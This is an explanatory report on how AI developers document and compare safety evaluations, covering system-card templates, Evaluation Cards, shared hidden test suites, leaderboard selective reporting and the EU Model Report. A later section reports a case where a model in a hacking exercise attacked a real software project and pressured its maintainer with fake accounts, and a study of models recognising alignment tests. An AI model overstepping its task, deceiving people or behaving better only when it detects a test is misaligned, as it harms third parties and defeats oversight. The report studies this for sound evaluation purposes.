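| Human expert scores for the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sample question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full elicitation conditions | No | No | No |
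| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

The virology test in the table is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. All three companies used some version of it. A company could improve its card immediately by copying its rivals' best reporting practices, often just by looking up expert scores or the number of questions in a benchmark's original paper.

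Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why leaving out expert scores matters. It compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than those but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so the comparison is imperfect.

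A virology result in OpenAI's card hid an improvement. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later gave both models the version it recommends, in which they must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version could probably no longer distinguish between strong models. OpenAI did clearly explain its changes to another benchmark, ProtocolQA, which it had converted from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

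Sample test material and elicitation conditions were among the weakest items. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning an attack. Elicitation is harder to summarize briefly, but developers make very different choices. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists one developer that counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts worked and another that allowed 12 attempts. For multiple-choice questions on biological risk, the second developer reported the model's consensus over 32 answers.

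Three cards from one spring are a small sample, and the people who scored them had helped write the standard. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed, so cards from 2026 might score better. McCaslin and colleagues called their standard "version 1" and invited others to extend it, but it is unclear whether any developer has formally adopted it. Its influence is easier to see in other proposals, such as the claim inventory that Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require.

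### Evaluation Cards

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, who collected the roughly 100,000 test results described earlier, doubted that evaluators would fill in another form, since few had adopted earlier ones. In June 2026 they released Evaluation Cards, records that software assembles mostly from public material.

Each card joins three kinds of record. The benchmark record covers what a test measures, how it is scored and its known limitations. A language model drafts this record from papers and data repositories, and the software checks the draft for factual consistency. The run record contains a score, any available settings and the organization that reported it. The model record has details such as release date and size. Matching these records is difficult because one source may list a model as "gpt-4" and another as "OpenAI GPT-4", so the software must first work out which names refer to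 the same model.

It also traces each score to an exact measurement. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. A reader who knew only the model, the benchmark's name and the score might compare that score with one from a different set of problems.

The cards help readers check whether the settings needed for a rerun are available, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether results from different sources or setups agree. Researchers can see every missing field, while policymakers get a short explanation in plain language.

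Ghosh and colleagues applied the cards to their collection, which covered 635 benchmarks, and could see which settings were missing. Scores were nearly always available, but most of the information needed to interpret them was missing. The maximum answer length was missing for 95.6% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the temperature setting for 93.9%. In tests of AI agents, every combination lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits placed on the agent. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for.

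Some of the blanks may reflect gaps in the collection itself. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching benchmark record, and the researchers took many results from leaderboards, so a developer may have published a setting somewhere the software didn't search. The automatic comparison also flags scores that differ by more than 5% without accounting for chance, so a flag on a small test may mean little.

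Evaluation Cards have no pass mark, and an incomplete record is still useful. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind them, shows missing values as gaps beside the published details rather than estimating them. Developers can submit corrections and add settings, including the number of attempts. This approach could cover far more models than STREAM because it doesn't depend on each developer's cooperation. But it can't recover details that nobody published, and missing details are the main problem with private tests for dangerous abilities.

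### Templates for evaluators and for whole organizations

Even a thoroughly documented test may mislead readers who don't know who ran it and under what terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for evaluators both inside and outside the developer. Evaluators would describe their expertise, what they tested and how, and what access, time and computing power they had. They would also disclose who chose and paid them and whether anyone reviewed their work. Throughout, they would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

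Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 from zero to two on each item. Reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process. Only three included anything on how the organization selected evaluators, on conflicts of interest or on contracts, and most of that concerned people hired to provide a human baseline. None stated when its findings would become out of date, such as after further fine-tuning. Scores varied even within one company, with average scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

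Government institutes have begun to publish similar guidance. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators report a test's purpose and method, the model's settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US standards agency NIST opened for public comment in early 2026, proposes practices that developers and testers could adopt voluntarily.

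The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is broader still. Organizations answer structured questions about how they follow the 11 actions in the G7's 2023 code of conduct. The framework opened in February 2025, and 25 organizations had published reports by early May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy.

Later that month, the OECD (2026) launched a second version that has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use other companies' systems. More than 50 organizations have pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, as well as the retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. A completed report can show whether a company has a process for managing risk, but it would do little to show which of two models is safer, because the questions cover an organization's practices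 and not the results of particular tests.

### When detail could help an attacker

The most serious objection to detailed templates is that the completed reports might help people who want to misuse the models. A full account of a biological test could reveal which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and a precise description of elicitation could teach someone how to get more dangerous help from a model.

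The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* responds to this by recommending different audiences for different details.

| Tier | Who would see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The research question, general methods, models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods and the details of elicitation |
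| Private | The developer and others directly responsible for managing the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

Under these tiers, the danger of publishing sample questions is a poor reason to leave them out. The Forum recommends that benchmark reports include one, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Forum, yet Reed and colleagues found no sample in any of their three cards. Publishing a single question also poses little risk of benchmark questions ending up in training data, which developers may worry about.

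The case for secrecy is stronger for elicitation. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish the details, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier. The Forum suggests that developers might instead publish how many hours they spent or the general kinds of tools they used. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the system card that it has seen them. The developer still gets credit under STREAM.

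Even so, much of what developers omit seems safe to publish. An attacker would learn little from the number of questions in a test, the size of the expert group or the temperature setting. Ghosh and colleagues found the same basic settings missing across a collection that includes ordinary mathematics and coding benchmarks, where disclosure would not help anyone build a weapon. Habit and lack of time probably explain more of the gaps than caution does.

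The Forum would also let the results affect how much a developer discloses. Some experts argue for greater openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to examine the evidence for that claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is a reasonable precaution, but it would make comparison hardest for the most dangerous models, because readers might have full test results for a weak model but only a risk rating of "high" for a strong one.

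The NeurIPS proposal requires a company to weaken its conclusions when it withholds evidence. The Forum's tiers have no such rule, so a company could keep the details in the private tier and still announce publicly that its model is safe.

### Box-ticking

Developers may also learn to complete a template without becoming more informative. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada expects templates to become more common but warns that very rigid ones could encourage gaming or discourage better methods. These risks matter more when a template is part of a company's legal obligations, as the EU's Model Report can be.

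McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by replacing vague questions with specific ones. A developer could satisfy "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with almost any paragraph, but a question about whether someone independently checked the answer key is harder to answer vaguely. They also had five people score two cards with a nearly final version of the standard, and clarified the wording afterwards.

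Some points are still easy to get. A developer that never tested its model under alternative conditions, or never compared its automated grader with human graders, can earn full credit on that item by explaining why. Staufer and colleagues' scoring similarly gives evaluators the maximum score for the review item if they admit that nobody reviewed their work and explain why.

This is defensible, because readers learn about a weakness they would otherwise have missed. But adding up the points is risky. A developer could advertise a nearly perfect STREAM score for a set of easy, poorly checked tests, and a busy official might take the score as a measure of safety. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard this way. However, the experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level, and those readers are the most likely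 to rely on a total.

Other criteria apply only in certain circumstances, and outsiders may not know whether those circumstances arose. For example, developers should disclose any problems that occurred while human experts were taking the test. If a card mentions no problems, there may have been none, or the developer may have left them out.

Completing the template seems manageable. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for every criterion and found that a few sentences were often enough. A developer that has run a test properly should already have most of the information, such as which version it tested and how many questions the model refused.

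### Comparing and checking completed templates

If OpenAI and Google had both completed STREAM for the virology test, readers could have seen whether the scores came from the same questions and answer format, and so whether comparing them was fair. If the versions differed, a fair comparison would still have required someone to run both models on one version, as SecureBio did with o3 and o1. STREAM also doesn't require companies to choose the same tests, so two developers could complete it perfectly and report no results on the same test.

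A template also cannot prescribe one set of conditions for everyone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which government AI institutes wrote mainly for outside testers, distinguishes scoring from elicitation, which includes prompting. Testers who compare models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. Identical prompts are appropriate for finding out which model responds better to a particular prompt, but testers may need different prompts to find the limit of each model's ability, because a prompt that suits one model could make another look incapable.

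A reader then has to judge, mainly from the template's elicitation section, whether each model got an equally good chance to perform well. The Network recommends that testers who adjust their methods during testing record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. With such a record, a reader could notice if a company spent weeks improving the prompts for one model and an afternoon on those for another. None of the three cards from 2025 described elicitation in full, so their readers had no good way to make that judgment.

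Templates help less with verification. A completed template lets experts find flaws in a test, as the invented virology result shows, but they still have to trust the developer's report that the model gave 41 correct answers and refused 30 questions. If an independent body confirms the withheld details, readers have some outside assurance about those details, though not necessarily about the score. Staufer and colleagues concede that a form can't guarantee its own accuracy, and note that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action.

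Templates also do little to prevent selective reporting, because STREAM's criteria apply mainly to the tests that a developer chooses to report. The template has a place to list other evidence behind the conclusion, which can include internal tests too sensitive to describe, but only the developer knows whether the list is complete.

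## Shared test suites that developers cannot see

Developers that fill in a template still choose and run their own tests. With a shared held-out suite, one outside organization would choose the test items, run them on several companies' models, and keep them secret so that the companies can't train their models on them. Readers could then compare scores from the same items and the same grader without having to take the developer's word for them.

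### How a shared suite works

The closest existing example for safety is AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers. It covers 12 hazard categories and has about 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones for each language. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, several suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the benchmark needed, and MLCommons divided them into the public and hidden sets.

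A developer can test its model on the practice prompts, but MLCommons' *Technical Users* does not allow it to publish those results. To get a score it can publish, the developer arranges an official test with MLCommons. The official test uses the secret prompts and a private grader, which is a group of AI models that judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules.

The organizer of a suite for the leading developers would have to settle at least six matters:

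| Decision | A sound arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the items | Several groups of specialists, each of which sees only its own items | One leak would not expose the whole suite |
| Who keeps them | An organization that no developer owns or controls | No company could train on the items or veto an inspection |
| How the models run | A named version of each model, with the same number of attempts and the same grader | Differences in score would come from the models |
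| Who sees the prompts | The organizer, a few reviewers and, often unavoidably, the company that hosts the model | Fewer people could leak them |
| Who publishes | The organizer, for every completed test | Developers could not withhold bad results |
| When items retire | On a fixed schedule, or at once after a leak, with publication afterwards | Outsiders could eventually check the items for mistakes |

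AILuminate meets only some of these conditions. For version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons tested 39 AI systems with and without attacks. No system got the top grade for safety, and none did better than "Good" at resisting the attacks. MLCommons removed the systems' names from the results, so buyers can't use the results to choose between products. It also warned that the grader made too many errors to be relied on for high-stakes decisions. The tests were only in English and had no follow-up questions. MLCommons planned a full version for the first quarter of 2026.

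### Prompts on the developer's servers

The leading American developers don't release the parameters of their best models, so a tester has to send each prompt to the developer's own servers, where the company can record it. The company could easily notice thousands of requests about weapons and fraud from one account. Even a company with no wish to cheat might later train on stored conversations that include the test prompts. The tester can keep the answer key private, but this gives little protection in a refusal test, because the right response to most of the prompts is to refuse.

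Epoch AI, a research organization that tests AI models, ran the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath, its mostly secret mathematics benchmark, without sending the problems to DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch used another company's servers and confirmed on public benchmarks that the model performed equally well there. Those servers failed so often that Epoch settled for a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise.

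Testers can't do this with a closed model. They have to rely on the developer not to keep the prompts, as is asked of signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, or on secure hardware that runs the model while hiding the prompts from the developer.

One study suggests that training on prompts similar to a test's can raise a model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A developer that serves its own model to the Arena can collect every prompt the model receives. The researchers trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test with similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks.

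The experiment suggests a weakness in AILuminate's design, because the practice and official prompts come from the same suppliers. A developer could train on the practice set and improve its official score without seeing a hidden prompt. That might make the model safer in general, or only better at handling prompts in the suppliers' style. MLCommons could find out which by adding some prompts from writers who had no part in the practice set.

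### FrontierMath and the developer that owned the test

The history of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, shows what can go wrong when a developer pays for a secret test. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. Under their agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about it.

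Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed written permission from OpenAI, one of the companies being tested, to show the problems to anyone else.

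Epoch disclosed that it had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, in a statement that appears in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. By then, OpenAI had reported a record score for its o3 model. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

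Later results allow a rough check for cheating. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for problems whose solutions OpenAI had and those whose solutions it did not.

| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

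If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, we would expect higher scores in the first column. The model scored higher there on Tiers 1–3 but lower on Tier 4, and Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI did not have five of them.

This is reassuring, but the check is weak. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, an unfair advantage would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. OpenAI also had the text of all 53, so it could have worked out its own solutions. It did not have the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems, but Epoch has to send them to OpenAI's servers to test a closed OpenAI model on them.

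Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Outside mathematicians might have found some of these errors sooner if they had seen the problems. A hidden safety suite could also contain mislabeled requests, as some published ones do. The organizer should therefore pay reviewers to check items they did not write, and publish the items once they are no longer used for testing.

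### Publishing the best of 27 versions

Keeping a test secret does not stop a company from publishing only its best result. Nobody can memorize the Arena's prompts in advance because users keep writing new ones. But Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had let a few companies enter many private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in early 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

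To measure the benefit, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling the Arena's organizers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the difference, but a company could have published the higher score and withdrawn the other. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

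The more versions a developer tests, the more it gains from choosing the one that scores highest. A margin of error of 20 points corresponds to a standard error of about ten. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the higher-scoring of two identical copies will score about six points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20 points too high. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so it could also have gained by finding the one that Arena users happened to like most.

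Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. This conflict of interest is a reason to be careful with their account of the Arena's motives, but it does not affect the experiment with identical copies.

The simplest protection for a safety suite would be to require the developer to name the version it intends to release before it sees any official score. The organizer would then publish the score whether or not the developer liked it. If the developer improved the model and retested it, the organizer would publish both scores.

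### Governments and rivals as testers

Government AI institutes have practised testing models together through the international network discussed earlier. Their second joint exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third, which covered AI agents and the risks of leaked information, fraud and hacking. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) names the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran the hacking tests. The exercises were meant to develop common methods, not to rank companies.

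Members have since worked in smaller groups. In 2026 the Singapore and South Korean institutes tested whether agents leak sensitive data during routine office tasks. They agreed on the agent's main features and the scoring criteria, but each built its own test environment to see whether the environment affected the findings. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* also warns, based on the earlier exercise, that automated and human graders can disagree because people view a task and its context differently. A shared suite would need one environment and one grader, or at least a measurement of how much the choice of each changes the scores.

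Epoch's notes on FrontierMath show that practical problems can make results less comparable even with one tester and one set of items. Newer models increasingly hit the limit on how much text they could process, so Epoch raised it tenfold. When Epoch tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's service kept failing on 21 of the 290 problems, and Epoch marked those answers wrong. The model scored only 10% overall, so the failures could have affected its score substantially. In a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, counting such failures as wrong answers would make the model look safer than it is, so the organizer should report them separately.

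In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic examined, among other things, whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves or helped with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

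The internal tests worked somewhat like a held-out suite, because neither company could prepare its models for the other's tests. But each company had probably used its own tests while developing its models, so Claude might have an advantage on Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's models might have one on OpenAI's. Each company also has a commercial interest in its rival's results, so a neutral tester would be more credible.

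The research organization FAR.AI took that role in July 2026, when it launched a ranking of the safeguards on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that FAR.AI tested the models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with a chemical, biological or hacking attack. Cost is a useful measure because it can keep rising as safeguards improve, while a refusal rate can't go above 100%.

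### Replacing old items

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. GPT-5.5 later reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points more, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Keeping the problems secret could not prevent this rise, because models also got better at problems they had not seen, but it gives readers more reason to believe that the improvement is real.

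*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a benchmark, launched in September 2026, of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August. Models must prove or disprove statements written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. No answers could leak at launch because none were known. Safety testers can't use this approach to test refusals, because they already know the right response. They have to write new items instead, which may be easier or harder than the old ones.

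Take a suite of 1,000 harmful requests whose organizer replaces half of them after a year. The old model failed 10% of the original suite, and it also failed 10% of the 500 items that the organizer kept. The new model fails only 8% of the refreshed suite, so its developer announces a safer model. The separate results for kept and replaced items look different:

| | 500 kept items | Other 500 items | Whole suite |
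|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, original suite | 50 failures (10%) | 50 failures (10%) | 100 failures (10%) |
| New model, refreshed suite | 60 failures (12%) | 20 failures (4%) | 80 failures (8%) |

The new model did slightly worse on the items given to both models. Its total was better only because the new items were much easier for it than the shared ones.

The organizer should not announce that the new model is less safe, either, because the kept items show a rise of only two percentage points, with a margin of error of about four if we treat the two results as separate samples. A careful organizer would conclude that the refreshed suite gives no good evidence of improvement.

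Running the old model on the new items would help a great deal. If it also failed 4% of them, its failure rate on the refreshed suite would be 7%, slightly better than the new model's 8%. Anthropic did this when it replaced its prompt-injection benchmark. An outside organizer can do it only while the old model is still available, and developers often withdraw old models.

Kept items can also reveal a leak. If a new model scored far better on the kept items than on the new ones, while the old model scored equally well on both, the organizer should suspect that the developer's training data included the kept items. A sensible plan would be to keep enough items for this comparison and replace the rest on a schedule announced in advance. Removing the items that the latest models pass would make the suite harder each year, so scores from different years would no longer be comparable.

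### Models that recognize tests

Test recognition is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that detects a safety test may behave better during the test than it would elsewhere.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) encountered this problem while investigating an accident in its own testing. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

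In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) created 100 simulated hacking exercises to test whether other models would do the same. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
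| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 appear to be much safer, but they also considered much more often in their written reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the apparent improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test.

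In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results from its software tools were fabricated. If it attacked because it had concluded that nobody real could be hurt, its score of 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. GPT-5.5 scored 0%, but when it stopped short of an attack, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was usually a practical obstacle. A more capable model with the same inclinations might therefore have gone further.

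Recognizing the tests may have biased the eight models' results by different amounts and in different directions, even though the comparison was fair by the usual standards because all the models faced the same kinds of exercises, with the same tester and scoring. The researchers also had to rely on what the models wrote about their reasoning, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

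Keeping tests secret prevents a model from learning during training that a particular scenario is a test, but the model can still work this out from the situation, for instance from a website that behaves oddly or a task that seems designed to tempt it. More realistic tests might be harder to recognise, and testers could report how often each model suspected it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues also advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model believes its surroundings are simulated. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them.

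Another of their experiments shows the limits of testing models with questions alone. They replayed the original incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm someone. When it continued its task without being asked, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces included. Such a model could score very well on a hidden suite of single questions.

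### Where a shared suite would be worth the cost

A shared suite would be most useful for refusals and jailbreaks. Testers can test both on public models without special permission, and a grader can usually judge the answer from the text. A neutral tester could therefore quickly improve on the figures developers now publish. For dangerous knowledge, such as virology, a shared suite would ensure that two companies used the same questions, but the tester would also need the developers' helpful-only models.

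A hidden shared test suite would be much less useful for assessing honesty and autonomous behaviour. A low failure rate on these tests may show only that the model detected the test, so organizers should publish the failures they find and avoid ranking models by small score differences. Monitoring real use probably provides better evidence about these risks, although developers control most of the records.

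Outsiders would also have to trust the organizer instead of the developer. That seems better if the organizer publishes every result, does not depend on one company for funding and lets reviewers see the hidden items. Independent funding is the hardest condition to meet. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4, and Epoch kept full editorial control and published a Tier 4 score of just 2%. But a tester that needs another contract may not always have that freedom. Several developers could pay into a common fund, or governments could pay, so that no company could punish the organizer for a bad score.

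## The EU Code of Practice and the Model Report

Templates and shared test suites depend on developers' willingness to take part, but the European Union can compel developers by law. Its AI Act sets safety duties for companies that offer the most capable models in Europe, and most of these companies have agreed to meet them by following a Code of Practice. Under the Code, a developer submits a detailed safety document, the Model Report, to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The public is entitled to much less information than the Office receives.

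### The law and the voluntary Code

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models at or near the frontier of capability that could do harm on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

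The Act requires developers to use "standardised protocols" in their evaluations but does not provide any. The Code adds some of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. The Commission published the final version in July 2025. Its safety rules are in a chapter that the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

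Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act either way. Those that sign and follow the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, while those that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A later Commission page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes the signatories as "most of the relevant providers" without naming them.

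The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about five to 15 companies. They warned that the 10^25 threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier, and urged the Commission to update it or find a better test. Otherwise, a small office might have to read long reports about models that pose little unusual risk.

### What a Model Report contains

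Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks that its model might pose. The Code then requires the following in the Model Report:

| Part | What the developer gives the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Description | How it built the model, how the model differs from its others, which versions it offers and how it intends the model to behave |
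| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, with what safety margin, and what would make that judgment wrong |
| Test results | All results relevant to systemic risk, and how it ran and scored each test and elicited the model's abilities |
| Samples | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Safeguards | The protections against misuse and theft, and the limitations of the safety measures |
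| External reports | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason no outsider evaluated the model |
| Outlook | How it expects to develop the model over the next six months |

Each company bases its reasons for proceeding on risk tiers defined in its own safety framework. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The safety margin must allow for mistakes such as weak elicitation. Developers must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. None of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues scored in 2025 stated which results would have changed its conclusion, so this last requirement is an advance on what developers were then publishing.

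The duty to submit "all" relevant results is at least as important, because it addresses selective reporting, which STREAM does little to prevent. A developer that ran ten tests relevant to systemic risk would have to give the AI Office all ten results, including the bad ones. A company might still decide that a bad result was irrelevant, but it must keep detailed records of its evaluations for at least ten years after release and hand them over on request, so officials could discover the omission.

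The rules on elicitation also require developers to work at least as hard to draw out the model's capabilities as the attackers they are worried about, and to test the model with the kinds of software and tools that people are likely to use with it. A developer that expected customers to build agents with its model could not rely on tests of the model alone. Such tests can make a model look much safer than it is inside agent software, as they did for GPT-5.5.

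Developers must compare scores with human baselines where these apply, and across versions of the model and test settings. A "version" is a variant of one model, such as the helpful-only version or one with extra tools, so the AI Office can see how much the safeguards or tools change a result. Developers must also describe how the new model's capabilities differ from those of their other models, but only at a high level, and they don't have to rerun their tests on earlier models.

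### What five samples can reveal

The random samples let officials read some of the answers that produced a score. In the invented virology test from the discussion of templates, where 30 of the 100 answers were refusals counted as wrong, a random sample of five would include at least one refusal about 84% of the time. An official who read the sample would probably notice that the score of 41% understated the model's ability.

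Five samples are much less useful for rare problems. If a model tries to deceive the tester in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one of five random runs shows it is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. Officials would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, whether or not it was randomly drawn, and by letting the AI Office ask for a larger sample. But the developer draws the sample, and officials can't confirm that it was random without the full set of results.

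### Deadlines and updates

The developer must send the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but doesn't have to wait for approval or any other reply. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, so officials might be reading the test results three weeks after the public started using the model. The company must still promptly send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risks.

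Developers must update the report when they have good reason to think their original justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident, a large improvement in the model or the discovery that a test was misleading. If a developer itself makes the change, such as by giving the model powerful new tools, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Each update includes a version number and a changelog explaining what changed and why.

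A company must also update the Model Reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The six-month deadline may rarely affect the leading companies. Anthropic published system cards for major new models in June, July and September 2026, and new models need Model Reports whatever the date of the last one.

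### When outsiders must test the model

By default, signatories must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves. The evaluators must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. They also need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security. The Code doesn't specify whether an evaluator that earns much of its income from one developer's fees counts as financially dependent. The developer chooses the evaluators and explains its choice to the AI Office.

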